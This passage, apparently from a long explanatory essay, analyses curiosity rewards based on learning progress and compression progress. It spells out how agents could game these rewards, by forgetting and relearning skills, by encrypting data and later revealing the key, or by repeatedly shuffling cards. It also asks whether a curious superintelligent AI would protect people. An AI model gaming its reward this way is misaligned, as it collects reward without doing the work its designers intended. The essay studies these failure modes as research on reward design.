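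This is close to a known result about reward design. Ng, Harada and Russell's *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) shows that adding the difference in a "potential" between two states does not change which policy is best. In the discounted form that Wiewiora (2003) gives, the extra reward is γ times the new potential minus the old one, and no cycle of states yields a net gain. If the potential is minus the error, and the learner's weights count as part of the state, this reward is

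eₜ₋₁ − γeₜ

Its discounted total is e₀ whatever the agent does, so on its own it would give the agent no reason to learn. Ordinary signed progress is lower by (1 − γ)eₜ at every step, a small penalty for the learner's remaining error. This penalty gives the agent a reason to learn, and to learn soon.

Clipping progress or taking its absolute value removes this protection. The table compares an agent that learns its data once and remembers it with an agent whose error goes from 1 to 0 and back to 1 ten times. The totals are undiscounted.

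| Agent | Final error | Signed progress | Clipped progress | Absolute progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learns once and remembers | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ten full cycles | 1 | 0 | 10 | 20 |

The second agent has retained nothing by the end, yet it earns ten times as much clipped progress as the first and twenty times as much absolute progress. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm described a similar failure in 1998, with a reward based on distance instead of error. They rewarded a program for getting closer to a goal on a simulated bicycle, and it learned to ride in a loop.

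### When signed progress fails too

The derivation assumes that the agent detects when its error rises. Many agents measure error only on the stream they are visiting, so they can miss increases that training causes on other streams.

Suppose a learner has a single weight w. Its error is (w − 1)² on stream A and (w + 1)² on stream B, so the best weight is 1 for A and −1 for B. The learner has mastered A, and the agent now trains it on B until w reaches −1. The error on B falls from 4 to 0, which earns the agent a reward of 4. The error on A rises from 0 to 4, but the agent isn't measuring it. Going back to A earns another 4. If the agent compares errors only within each visit, ten visits earn 40 in signed progress, while the combined error is still 4. A weight of 0 would have reduced the combined error to 2, but w passes through 0 on every visit without stopping there.

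*Towards Eliminating Catastrophic Forgetting in the Curriculum Learning of Math Reasoning Tasks* (2026) argues that such losses are unavoidable when tasks have different best weights. Its proof covers smooth, strongly convex error functions, which have a single lowest point, as in this example. Large neural networks don't meet that condition, but they also forget.

One fix is to store the last error on A and compare the next measurement with it, however long the agent has been away. The return to A then starts with a penalty of 4, which cancels the reward for relearning. But an agent can lose this baseline while it is away. In Learning Progress Monitoring, for example, the error model's fixed-size memory may hold no errors from A after a long absence. If the error model still predicts a low error on A, the agent gets a penalty when it returns. If the error model has forgotten A too, there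 may be no penalty, and the agent can be rewarded again for relearning. The dynamics model's own memory of past observations should reduce forgetting, but Hou and colleagues tested the method on noise and did not test this.

The γ-progress reward from Kim and colleagues has a similar weakness. After several thousand updates on other data, the older copy of the network has forgotten A about as thoroughly as the current one, so the agent returns to A without a penalty and earns the full reward for learning it again.

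Relearning may earn more reward per step than learning something new. *Energy Weighted Learning Progress Guided Interleaved Multi-Task Learning* (Say et al., 2025) refers to "relearning savings", meaning that a learner recovers forgotten material efficiently. If a skill took 100 steps to learn and takes 20 to relearn, the second round earns five times as much reward per step.

Some of this relearning is useful. Say and colleagues describe a study in which students who practised mathematics problems in mixed order scored higher on tests one day and 30 days later than students who practised one kind at a time. In their own simulations, a robot that used learning progress to switch among tasks did better than one that learned them in sequence. Rewarding an agent for going back to old material is a problem only if the agent keeps collecting the reward without improving its memory of the material.

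### Why designers count losses as gains

Designers still use absolute progress because a program that chooses tasks by recent signed progress will avoid a skill that is getting worse, just when that skill needs practice. *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning* therefore chooses tasks by the absolute slope of the learning curve, so that the student returns to tasks it is forgetting. A later curriculum for *Minecraft* also counts both improvement and decline as progress.

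Chartouny and colleagues make the same argument for people. They cite an experiment in which exploratory responses rose from 5% to 40% within three or four trials of a change in the task, then slowly fell back to 5%. They also cite evidence that infants explore objects more after the objects surprise them. Both findings fit a reward for absolute progress and a reward for prediction error equally well. In a third, more specific study, absolute progress explained people's behaviour and changes in pupil size during an arithmetic task better than signed progress did.

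### A robot arm that notices its own decline

The best-known system of this kind is *CURIOUS* (Colas, Fournier and colleagues, 2018), which controls a simulated robot arm in front of two cubes. The arm can practise four skills: reaching a point with its gripper, pushing a cube to a place on the table, picking up a cube and placing it at a point in space, and stacking one cube on the other. The paper calls these skills modules, but each is a kind of goal, unlike the frozen representations in Curious Dr. MISFA. A single network controls the arm for all four skills, so practising one can make the arm worse at another.

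In one episode out of ten, the agent tests itself on a random skill, without the random variation that it normally adds to its actions. Its competence C at a skill is the success rate over the last 300 tests of that skill. Progress is

LP = C(now) − C(300 tests ago)

The agent then chooses skill i, out of N skills, with probability

0.4 / N + 0.6 × |LPᵢ| / (sum of |LP| over all skills)

The first term guarantees that every skill gets some practice. The table uses invented success rates to show how the program chooses a skill, and what would happen if it counted declines as zero.

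| Skill | Success rate, earlier and now | Progress | Practice with absolute progress | Practice with clipped progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.00 | 10% | 10% |
| Push | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.00 | 10% | 10% |
| Pick and place | 0.80, 0.70 | −0.10 | 25% | 10% |
| Stack | 0.20, 0.50 | 0.30 | 55% | 70% |

The agent uses the same probabilities to decide which skills to train on from its stored experience, so an attempt at stacking can also provide practice at pushing.

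In one run, success at picking and placing dropped after about 80,000 episodes, apparently because the network was training on other skills. Absolute progress for that skill rose, and the agent practiced it more. Colas and colleagues could not trigger forgetting at will, so they tested the response by damaging a skill. They replaced the stacking task with one of pushing the second cube, let the agent learn for 237,500 episodes, and then shifted its perception of that cube by 0.05 units, the largest error that counts as a success. Average success over the four skills fell by about a quarter. The agent took 43,000 episodes to recover 95% of its earlier performance, compared with 78,000 for an agent that chose skills at random.

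This shows that following progress speeds up recovery, but not how much of the speedup comes from using the absolute value. Colas and colleagues did not test an agent that used clipped progress, which would still have given the damaged skill at least 10% of its practice, and more as soon as the skill began to improve. A shifted sensor also differs from forgetting, because the network has to learn something new rather than recover what it once knew.

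The absolute value also turns chance variation into apparent progress. If a skill always succeeds half the time, its measured progress over 300 tests will be off by about 0.03 on average. Because the formula divides by the total, this skill will still take 70% of the practice if the other three are stable at 0% or 100%. *Control What You Can* (Blaes, Vlastelica Pogančić and colleagues, 2019) includes tests with a similar object, which responded in only half of all attempts. Its task chooser also uses the absolute change in success rate, with a small bonus for surprising events.

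### Does the loophole matter in practice?

In CURIOUS, progress affects only the choice of skill. The network that moves the arm gets a reward of 0 when it reaches a goal and −1 when it doesn't, so it has no incentive to fail. The program that chooses skills follows a fixed formula and does not learn which choices bring more progress later. If training on stacking damages pushing, the program assigns more practice to pushing but does not credit stacking for the damage. Blaes and colleagues also reward the arm's movements separately from the choice of task.

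The agent can still forget and relearn skills in a cycle unintentionally. Practicing pushing may make it worse at stacking, which leads it to practice stacking and get worse at pushing. Colas and colleagues say that using the absolute value of learning progress only partly solves the problem of forgetting in a single network. Their quick tests worked with ten skills, but they expect the system to fail with many more and suggest dividing the skills among several networks.

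The loophole would be more dangerous if the agent learned its choices from the sum of absolute changes across all streams. Suppose visiting one stream improves it by 0.1 but makes another worse by 0.5, while visiting a different stream improves it by 0.4 and damages nothing. The first visit is rewarded with 0.6 and the second with 0.4, so even an agent that cares only about its next reward could learn to prefer the harmful visit. If progress is clipped, or the agent measures only the stream it is visiting, the damage itself adds no reward, and the agent would have to plan at least one visit ahead to benefit from it.

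It therefore makes sense to use absolute changes to decide what needs attention, but to base the reward on signed changes measured on fixed test data. Signed progress still gives the agent a reason to repair a lost skill, because it has already lost reward for forgetting and relearning earns the full amount.

### Keeping old knowledge

A learner that doesn't forget has nothing to relearn. Curious Dr. MISFA prevents forgetting by freezing finished modules, and it gives no reward for streams they already represent. In *Neuro-Inspired Fragmentation and Recall to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Curiosity* (2023), Hwang, Hong and colleagues describe FARCuriosity, which stores unfinished predictors as well as finished ones and brings them back when they are needed. FARCuriosity rewards prediction error rather than progress, so a forgotten place gives reward again as soon as the agent returns,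 before it has relearned anything.

The forgetting problem appeared in the game *James Bond*, which always starts with the same image. The random network distillation (RND) reward for that image should have fallen as the agent kept seeing it, but it rose throughout training. As the agent survived longer, its network trained on more other scenes between starts. In a separate maze test, Hwang and colleagues rewarded agents for reaching views they had rarely seen. An agent with lasting visit counts scored 0.6, but the score was almost zero when the counts shrank by 0.1% at each iteration, which halves them in about 700 iterations.

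FARCuriosity starts a new predictor when the current prediction error exceeds ten times its recent average, unless the scene resembles one it has stored. It stores the old predictor with the observation that triggered the change, and loads it again when the agent sees something nearly identical to that observation. In *James Bond*, FARCuriosity scored 13,073 on average, compared with 2,946 for RND and 3,061 for an agent without any curiosity reward, so RND's reward had not helped. FARCuriosity beat RND in eight of 16 games, mostly visually varied ones, but did worse in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where Hwang and colleagues suspect that it divides similar scenes unnecessarily.

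Unnecessary divisions would be a bigger problem with a progress reward. Every new predictor starts untrained, so the agent could be rewarded again for the same progress by triggering a new one in a familiar place. FARCuriosity also keeps at most 800 predictors and replaces the least recently used, so the agent would have to relearn whatever the replaced predictor had learned.

A fixed test set doesn't prevent forgetting, but it keeps the agent from being rewarded twice for the same skill, because the agent loses reward when its score falls. Researchers often have such a set but use it only to evaluate the agent. For example, Kovač, Laversanne-Finot and Oudeyer (2022), in *GRIMGEP*, test their agents on fixed goals that the agents never see in advance. The agent itself sorts camera images into clusters and favours those where its success is rising or falling. To use the test goals for the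 reward, someone would have to choose them before knowing what the agent could learn, and old skills would have to be tested repeatedly. With ten streams and 100 test items for each, every full measurement takes 1,000 predictions.

An option that needs less computation is to store the lowest error reached on each stream and reward only new lows. If the error went from 1 to 0 and back ten times, the agent would receive a total reward of 1. But it would get nothing for repairing a forgotten skill, and one measurement that was too low by chance could prevent it from being rewarded for later improvement.

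### Has any agent forgotten on purpose?

No published report appears to describe an agent that learned to forget in order to earn a progress reward. The drop in CURIOUS and the rising reward in *James Bond* were side effects of training on other data.

The closest case comes from *Remember to be Curious* (2026), which trains a camera agent to explore buildings. The agent gets a reward whenever a view differs enough from its world model's prediction, so this too is a reward for error. The full system builds a lasting 3D reconstruction of everything the agent has seen. When the researchers limited the reconstruction to the last 64 frames, agents explored only nearby areas. With an older kind of learned model that kept no lasting record of the building, they spun in place or got stuck against objects. The paper's explanation is that agents kept getting new rewards for places the model had forgotten.

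The agents may well have learned to profit from forgetting, since they trained on that reward. But the 64-frame limit discarded old views wherever the camera went, so the agents did not have to cause the forgetting themselves. Spinning in place could also mean that training had failed.

To show that an agent forgets deliberately, researchers would need to let it choose between data that damages an old skill and equally learnable data that does not. If the agent came to prefer the damaging data when rewarded for absolute progress, but not when rewarded for signed progress on a fixed test set, the reward would be the likely cause. None of the experiments described here offers that choice.

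## Manufacturing data that is easy to compress

If an agent's reward is signed progress on fixed test data, it gains nothing by forgetting and relearning, but someone has to choose the data. Schmidhuber's compression-progress principle removes the need to choose by testing the agent on everything it has observed. The agent still can't gain from forgetting, because its old observations stay in the test. But its actions determine what it observes, so it can fill the test with data that looks random at first and later turns out to be simple.

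### Bits saved on the same history

Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, describes an agent that stores its entire history of observations, actions and rewards, and keeps looking for shorter ways to encode it. Whenever its compressor improves, the agent receives

reward = C(old compressor, history) − C(new compressor, history)

where C is the cost of encoding the history, in bits. If the old compressor needs 10,500 bits and the new one 10,200, the reward is 300.

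Both terms use the same history because new observations usually make the history longer. Suppose the history took 10,000 bits, the latest observation raised that to 10,500, and an improved compressor then reduced it to 10,200. An agent that compared 10,000 with 10,200 would lose 200 bits, even though its compressor had saved 300.

An agent can also earn reward by finding a better explanation of old observations, because the history includes everything it has observed. Schmidhuber's example is Newton's law of gravity, a short piece of code that compresses the records of falling apples. General relativity then compressed the data further by explaining deviations from Newton's predictions.

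Schmidhuber estimates that half the capacity of a human brain could store a lifetime of input at about 100,000 bits per second, roughly the rate of a film at reasonable resolution. But re-encoding all of it is slow, so in his design the compressor runs alongside the controller and delivers a reward whenever it finishes an improvement, possibly long after the actions that made it possible.

C can be the length in bits of the program that reproduces the history, or that length plus the base-2 logarithm of the program's running time. With the second definition, halving the running time lowers C as much as shortening the program by one bit.

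### Science, songs and jokes

Schmidhuber uses the formula to distinguish beauty from interest. Data is beautiful to an observer who can encode it in few bits, and interesting only while the number of bits needed is falling. A dark room soon becomes completely predictable and a screen of static never does, so both are boring.

He then extends the idea to much of human culture. In his account, physicists design experiments whose results a new law will compress, and a discovery is an unusually large saving in bits. Artists combine familiar things that share a regularity the observer had not noticed, so the observer needs fewer bits for the combination than for the parts separately. He explains jokes in the same way. Scientists write the regularity down, while a person looking at a painting may feel the compression progress without knowing which memories have become simpler.

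The theory also predicts that a listener will avoid both a song he has just heard ten times and one whose rhythm and harmony are wholly unfamiliar. People who have studied twelve-tone music tend to appreciate Schönberg more than those who haven't, presumably because they can find the structure in his music.

Most of the evidence for this is anecdotal. Schmidhuber learned to juggle after the age of 25 and noticed in the mirror that he grinned whenever he improved. He proposes a better test, in which people would learn to predict sequences of events and report how rewarding they find it. The test would show whether the reward peaks when their predictions improve fastest. In all his examples, he starts with something people enjoy and then looks for a saving in bits. This doesn't show that people would enjoy every large saving, and the main objection to the principle is that some large savings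 are worthless.

### Encrypting a row of ones

Schmidhuber presented the idea at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of technology. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on making advanced AI safe, was in the audience. MIRI's *AI Alignment*, a transcript of his 2016 talk, includes his account of the exchange. He told Schmidhuber that science does help an agent compress its observations, but that the agent would get the most reward by building something that encrypts streams of ones and zeros and then reveals the key. The key would let the agent compress seemingly random digits to a plain row of ones.

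Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum*, an entry in an online reference work, adds that the device would generate its keys internally. It must do so because an agent that already knew the key could decode the stream on arrival, leaving no further compression to gain later.

The way reward is calculated explains why the device would earn the agent so much. Each observation adds bits to the encoded history, and the agent is rewarded for the bits that each improvement in the compressor removes. Without discounting, the agent's lifetime reward is therefore the number of bits added minus the number left at the end. The most rewarding data takes many bits to encode when it arrives but few once the compressor has improved. The table uses invented figures for 1,000 bits of raw input from each source.

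| What the agent observes | Bits added on arrival | Bits left at the end | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dark room | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Static | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Falling objects, before it knows the law of gravity | 600 | 400 | 200 |
| Encrypted ones, with the key revealed later | 1,000 | about 0 | about 1,000 |

If the compressor can always store the raw input, no source can add more than 1,000 bits, so none can do much better than the encrypted stream. The key takes some space, but one short key can decrypt a very long stream.

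Arbital treats this as an example of a general mistake. A designer considers several things an agent might do, finds that the one with the highest reward is also good, and concludes that the agent will do good things. But the agent can search a larger set of options, which may include one with a higher reward but little or no value. Schmidhuber thought of art and science but overlooked encryption.

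It is less clear whether Schmidhuber made this mistake. Arbital reports that he proposed compression progress as the best and most moral goal for an AI, and Yudkowsky mocks it as the "one true utility function". But the talk's title, as Discover gives it, mentions only curiosity, creativity, art, science, music and humour. In his 2008 paper, Schmidhuber presents curiosity mainly as a way to help agents solve problems that other people set them, especially when external rewards are rare, and says explicitly that he is ignoring the possibility that curiosity is harmful. The objection is much stronger against an agent whose only goal is compression progress than against one that also has a job to do, though a large enough curiosity reward could make even the second agent neglect its job.

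### A million bits from a twenty-bit seed

Steve Rayhawk made a similar objection in 2009 using a pseudorandom number generator, a program that turns a short random string, called a seed, into a long sequence that looks random. Moshe Looks reports the objection in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (2010) and works out when it applies. The agent first observes 2ⁿ bits of output from an n-bit seed that it doesn't know. It then looks up the seed and replaces the whole sequence with the seed and the generator's code.

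When n is 20, the sequence has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 bits, or about ten seconds of input at the rate Schmidhuber estimates for humans. The reward for looking up the seed depends on what the agent counts against it and how much computing the agent can do. The table leaves out the generator's code, which has a fixed length.

| Agent | Cost before using the seed | Cost after using it | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
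| Unlimited search, computing time free | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Unlimited search, logarithmic charge for time | 44.3 | 40 | 4.3 |
| Cannot search for the seed | 1,048,596 | 20 | 1,048,576 |

An agent that isn't penalized for computing time can find the seed on its own. It can store about 20 bits from the start of the sequence, along with a program that tries every possible seed until one reproduces them, so being told the seed wouldn't save it any storage.

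If time has a logarithmic cost, the search is slightly more expensive. Testing 2²⁰ seeds against 20 bits each takes about 21 million steps, and the logarithm of that is 24.3. Generating the sequence from a known seed takes about a million steps, which cost 20. The agent therefore gains the difference of 4.3 bits, or log₂ n. (Looks gives the two costs as n + log n and n, which leaves n bits out of each but gives the same difference.)

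The agent in the last row has to store the full sequence, plus the 20-bit seed after seeing it, so its reward is more than a million bits. Looks points out that Schmidhuber intended the principle for agents like this one, which can't search exhaustively.

The objection is stronger than it looks with Rayhawk's numbers. An agent with time to read the sequence could test every seed with only about 20 times as much work, because the sequence has as many bits as there are seeds. A designer could defeat this search by using a longer seed for a sequence of the same length. A 128-bit seed has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, too many for any realistic agent to try.

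A longer seed also weakens the protection from charging for time. For a seed of k bits and a sequence of L bits, the same calculation gives a reward of about

k + log₂ k − log₂ L

as long as searching for the seed costs no more than storing the sequence. For Rayhawk's sequence this is log₂ n, but for a 128-bit seed and the same million bits it is 115. With a 1,000-bit seed and a 2,000-bit sequence, the reward is about 999 bits, half the length of the sequence. So a logarithmic charge removes most of the reward in Looks's example, but an agent that chose its own seeds could get much of it back.

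### When the trick pays only once

The objection also depends on what counts as the compressor. Suppose the agent has already watched one encrypted stream, received the key and learned how to decrypt. It then watches another million bits, encrypted with a new 128-bit key. When that key arrives, the old and new compressors must both encode a history that includes it.

If "compressor" means the agent's current description of its history, the old description contains a million random-looking bits and the new one contains only the key. The agent gets the full reward again and can repeat this forever. If "compressor" means a general method of compression, the old method already includes decryption and can use the new key as well as the new method can. The difference is then zero, so the agent earns nothing beyond its earlier reward for learning to decrypt.

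Schmidhuber's paper supports both interpretations. It defines cost as the length of a program that reproduces the history, which suggests a description. But one of its examples of an improved compressor is a neural network of the same size that predicts better, which suggests a method. Looks uses the first, since in his calculation learning a seed is itself an improvement.

The stricter interpretation is closer to what Schmidhuber wanted, because it rewards only regularities that the agent did not already know how to use. But it would not close the loophole completely. A limited compressor can't check all of a lifetime's data for possible keys, so the agent could keep inventing new ciphers or putting the keys in new places. How long this kept earning rewards would depend on how general the compressor had become.

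Looks thanks Schmidhuber for discussing the paper with him, but Schmidhuber does not seem to have published a reply. The definition Herrmann and Schmidhuber adopted in 2026 has the same problem. A revealed key still counts as interesting in context, because they apply that term to any new observation that makes older data easier to describe.

### Paying more for what matters

Looks suggests weighting compression progress by the importance of the data, so that progress on books or pictures of human faces would count but progress on pseudorandom sequences would not. He admits this is less elegant than the original principle but thinks it may be more practical.

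The proposal describes people convincingly. People don't enjoy learning the password to a file full of ones, but many enjoy crosswords and detective stories, whose authors also hide a simple explanation and reveal it later. Looks argues that even music and mathematics are rooted in bodily experience, and that this makes them worth compressing.

Weighting data by subject has two weaknesses as a design for an AI. Someone has to supply the weights, so the agent no longer computes its reward from its own state alone. The agent could also manufacture data on a highly weighted subject. If faces have a high weight, it could build a device that draws a million different faces from a hidden seed and then reveals the seed. To prevent this, the weights would have to depend on where the data came from or why it matters, which is much harder to specify than the data's subject.

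Looks's other qualification concerns timing. Experiments suggest that people and many animals value a reward r that is t steps away at about r / (1 + t), rather than at rγᵗ, as with an ordinary discount factor γ. If the choice is between a reward of 10 and a reward of 15 one step later, a person prefers to wait when the smaller reward is ten steps away, because the two are worth 0.91 and 1.25. When the smaller reward is available immediately, they are worth 10 and 7.5, so the person takes the smaller one. With ordinary discounting at γ = 0.9, the larger reward would be the better choice both times.

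People may therefore spoil their own enjoyment by taking progress too quickly, as when a reader turns to the last page of a mystery. Looks expects people to prefer experiences that control the pace for them, even if a perfectly rational agent could get more total progress elsewhere. This helps explain why human taste doesn't follow the formula, but it would not stop an AI with ordinary exponential discounting from building the encryption device.

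### Would a real learner find it?

An agent trained on a reward with a bad maximum won't necessarily reach that maximum. Encrypting data increases the agent's reward only if its compressor can use the key. A neural network that learns by small adjustments is very unlikely to discover how to undo a strong cipher, even when given the key. For such an agent, the encrypted stream is noise and gives no reward.

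The agent also has to find the right actions. It gets no reward for building the device or watching the stream until it sees the key and decodes the data. Schmidhuber's 2008 formula counts all rewards up to the end of the agent's life without discounting later ones, so a perfect planner would accept the delay. An agent that learns by trial and error would have to complete the whole sequence by accident at least once. Curious agents give up on useful streams with slow starts because of the same difficulty.

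These obstacles are smaller for more capable agents. An agent that can write and run programs needs only a few lines of code to encrypt a file under a key it hasn't seen, and it could also write the code to decrypt it. Roughly the same abilities therefore make the trick both easy and rewarding. Arbital's argument about options applies here too, because a curious agent's good behaviour while it lacks the tools to build such a device is weak evidence of how it will behave once it has them.

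Less capable learners could manufacture easy data without cryptography. Suppose a robot can shuffle a deck of cards and look through it. The order of 52 cards takes about 226 bits to record. If the robot's compressor needs twenty looks to recognise that the order is the same each time, those looks add about 4,520 bits to the robot's history, and the compressor then reduces those 4,520 bits to about 226. The robot gets a reward for saving about 4,300 bits, then shuffles the deck and starts again. It never learns anything useful, but each order is learnable, so the usual defences against noise would not help.

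Of the systems described so far, Curious Dr. MISFA comes closest to manufacturing data that is easy to compress. It could earn reward by alternating between two video streams and learning the resulting pattern. This reward soon runs out, because the agent earns nothing more for a pattern it has stored and two streams can be mixed in only a few ways, whereas a deck of cards gives a new pattern with every shuffle.

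Nobody seems to have published an experiment that gives a compression-progress agent an encryption device, or even a deck of cards. The card version would take few resources to run. If the agent kept shuffling when it could have learned something useful instead, that would show that this failure doesn't require superhuman intelligence.

### Would a curious AI keep people around?

Schmidhuber has also used curiosity to argue that people have little to fear from advanced AI. The Hindu summarised this argument in a 2017 headline, *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us*. In a talk transcribed on organism.earth, he predicts that AI scientists will be "super interested" in how they emerged from human civilisation. According to a podcast interview description on VoiceRank, he also argues that this fascination would motivate them to protect life.

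An agent that values only compression progress gets no more reward from a subject once it understands it. Schmidhuber accepts this, and in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Juergen Schmidhuber* (2018) he predicts that AIs will be fascinated by life at first and lose interest once they understand it, as people do with anything they understand. He expects them to then find others of their own kind the most interesting source of information.

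The best counterargument is that people may never stop being surprising. Herrmann and Schmidhuber describe biological systems as an "almost endless well of regularities", and human societies keep producing new art, technology and mistakes. An agent could therefore keep making learning progress by observing people for a very long time. But it could spend the same time observing something else, including data it had manufactured to be more rewarding.

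Interest in a subject does not always lead an agent to protect it. The reward formula counts what the agent learns about people but has no term for their welfare. The agent could learn a lot about people from recordings, or from experiments that harm them. If it had stored enough data, it could keep finding regularities in human history after the last human had died.

Schmidhuber offers a different reassurance in the consulting firm BCG's 2017 interview *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. He says that superintelligent AIs will be no more interested in people than people are in ants. He adds that people don't kill ants just for being less intelligent, and that all the ants on Earth still weigh about as much as all the humans. This argument relies on indifference rather than curiosity. It is also less reassuring about what would happen to individuals, since people destroy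 ant nests when they want the land for something else.

He made a much bleaker prediction in *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, an email interview. Quoting one of his own papers, he said that attempts to ensure there will be only provably friendly AIs "seem doomed". He expected users to give self-improving AIs many different goals, often in conflict with human ones, and he expected competition for physical resources to decide which goals survived. In that case, even an AI whose curiosity made it protective of people would have to compete with AIs that had no interest in protecting them.

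## Choosing training tasks for neural networks and language models

An agent that shuffles its own cards can produce easy data forever, so engineers who use progress to train neural networks usually fix the list of tasks in advance. A separate program, the scheduler, only chooses which of these tasks the network trains on next. Here the data streams are sets of training tasks, such as puzzles or kinds of maths problem. As in CURIOUS, only the choice of task depends on progress, so the network isn't rewarded for forgetting and relearning.

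### A bandit that sets the syllabus

*Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks* (Graves, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) draws on Lopes and Oudeyer's strategic student and treats task selection as a non-stationary bandit problem, with each task as an arm. At each step, the scheduler picks a task and the network trains on a batch of examples from it. The scheduler's reward is the amount the network learned divided by the time the batch took to process.

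Their bandit algorithm, Exp3.S, keeps a weight for each task and is more likely to pick tasks with higher weights, but 5% of the time it picks uniformly at random. It divides each reward by the probability of the choice that earned it, so a task with a one-in-twenty chance of being picked gets credit for twenty times its reward, which makes up for how rarely it is picked. The algorithm also shares a little of each task's weight with the others, so the weight of a rarely picked task can catch up. Version 2.0 of Curious Dr. MISFA added up rewards without either correction, which helps explain why it could get stuck on an early choice.

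Graves and colleagues compared several ways to measure learning. The table shows how the main ones performed compared with choosing tasks uniformly at random. In the copying test, the network had to repeat a sequence a given number of times. The bAbI test had 20 kinds of simple reasoning question.

| Signal | What it measures | Copying | bAbI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction gain | fall in error on the batch just used for training | somewhat faster | clearly better |
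| Self prediction gain | fall in error on a fresh batch from the same task | somewhat faster | better, by less |
| Target prediction gain | fall in error on the hardest task | somewhat faster | – |
| Gradient prediction gain | a quick estimate of prediction gain | much worse | no better |
| Variational complexity gain | increase in the information stored in the weights | about the same choices | poor |
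| Gradient variational complexity gain | a quick estimate of the same increase | about twice as fast | faster at first, then slightly worse |
| L2 gain | increase in the total squared size of the weights | much worse | no better |

Prediction gain has the same fault as the one-observation measure that paid 0.05 for every flip of a fair coin. Graves and colleagues worked out how large the false reward is. For small updates with a step size of α,

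expected prediction gain = true progress + α × variance of the gradient

The gradient for each example describes how training on it would change the network. In the coin example, true progress is zero, so the reward comes entirely from variance in the gradient. Self prediction gain removes this contribution to the reward by testing the network on different examples from those it just trained on, but drawing a second batch makes each measurement noisier.

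Prediction gain was still the most consistent error-based signal. One likely reason is that the network trained on batches of 16 or 32 sequences, and averaging over 32 independent sequences reduces the variance of the gradient 32-fold. Linke and colleagues compare prediction gain to error reduction, which failed in their bandit tests, but prediction gain measures the error before and after an update on the same batch.

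The complexity signals are closer to compression progress. Storing more information in a network's weights is worthwhile only if it shortens the description of the data by more than the amount of information added. A network trained on this principle should store more when the data contain a pattern than when they are noise. To measure the stored information, Graves and colleagues gave each weight a range of plausible values and calculated how much that range had changed from a default. If the default has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a weight with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 stores about 1.2 bits.

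They first tried the signals on eleven sources of artificial text, ranging from nearly random letters to close imitations of the King James Bible. Most of the complexity signals soon led the scheduler to the most structured source. The error-based signals pushed it in the same direction, but more slowly and less decisively.

The copying test had 169 tasks, with sequences of 1 to 13 items and 1 to 13 repeats. A network that trained only on the hardest task learned nothing. With gradient variational complexity gain, the scheduler first chose short sequences with many repeats, and later long sequences with few repeats. The network also improved on many tasks that the scheduler rarely chose.

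Graves and colleagues found uniform sampling to be "a surprisingly strong benchmark". They suggest that the tasks a network is learning quickly change its weights the most, so training follows a kind of curriculum even when tasks are sampled at random. A scheduler mainly saves time that would otherwise be wasted on the other tasks.

### Eighty-two items in *Minecraft*

*Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain* (Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021) used learning progress to train an agent in the video game *Minecraft*. Each task was to obtain one of 107 items within five minutes. Dirt is easy to collect, but a diamond requires a series of tools, each made from materials that the agent must find first.

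The scheduler keeps two running averages of success for each item. The fast one follows the measured success rate, and the slow one follows the fast one. Progress is the difference between them. In the example below, each average moves halfway towards its target at every update, and both start at zero.

| Measured success | Fast average | Slow average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
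| 0.80 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| 0.80 | 0.650 | 0.475 | 0.175 |
| 0.80 | 0.725 | 0.600 | 0.125 |
| 0.80 | 0.763 | 0.681 | 0.081 |

The difference peaks shortly after the agent improves and then fades. It also fades if success levels off well below 100%. For example, the agent can collect jungle planks only if it starts in a jungle. If that happens 20% of the time, its success rate can't exceed 20%. A scheduler that selects tasks of medium difficulty might keep choosing jungle planks, but one that follows progress will switch to other tasks.

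Kanitscheider and colleagues wanted the agent to learn many items rather than perfect a few, so they transformed the averages before subtracting them:

f(p) = 0.9p / (0.1 + 0.8p)

An improvement from 0% to 5% then counts as 0.32, while one from 95% to 100% counts as about 0.006. The scheduler gives roughly 90% of the practice to the 20% of tasks with the most progress.

The agent also received a bonus for collecting items it had not been asked for. In some runs the bonus covered every item, and in others it covered only items the agent still obtained less than 10% of the time. An item counted as learned if the agent succeeded at least 5% of the time.

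| How the scheduler chose tasks | Bonus | Items learned |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformly at random | none | 17 |
| Uniformly at random | all items | 43 |
| Uniformly at random | items not yet reliable | about 70 |
| By absolute progress | items not yet reliable | 82 |
| By clipped progress | items not yet reliable | 79, with repeated losses |

The bonus therefore accounts for most of the increase from 17 to 82 items. Choosing tasks by progress added about 12 items, though these were among the hardest. The experiment did not test choosing tasks by progress without the bonus.

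The last two rows compare clipped progress with absolute progress, which the tests of CURIOUS did not do. With clipped progress, the agent repeatedly forgot how to obtain a large share of its items and then relearned them. If it got better at collecting saplings, the scheduler sent it to the surface more often, where it improved at other surface items too. Meanwhile, it forgot how to work underground, and clipped progress counted that loss as zero. After 1,000 to 2,000 training steps, the scheduler detected some new improvement underground, and the agent quickly recovered those skills. With absolute progress, the scheduler sent the agent back underground as soon as its skills there began to decline.

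Kanitscheider and colleagues published the study as "partial work" and acknowledge that it lacks comparisons with other methods, tests of the separate components and a thorough review of earlier research. They plot only one run for each row of the table because a run took 21 days on 32 graphics processors. They report that results varied little between runs but do not say by how much.

### Scheduling by the size of the update

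Schedulers for language models mostly work in post-training, when developers use reinforcement learning to improve a model that can already write fluent text. In a common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to each problem. A program called a grader marks them, for instance by comparing each answer with a known solution or by running tests on the model's code. Each answer then gets an advantage:

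advantage = (answer's score − group's average score) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If all the answers pass or all of them fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. This wastes a lot of compute, because generating the answers takes up a major part of the compute used in training.

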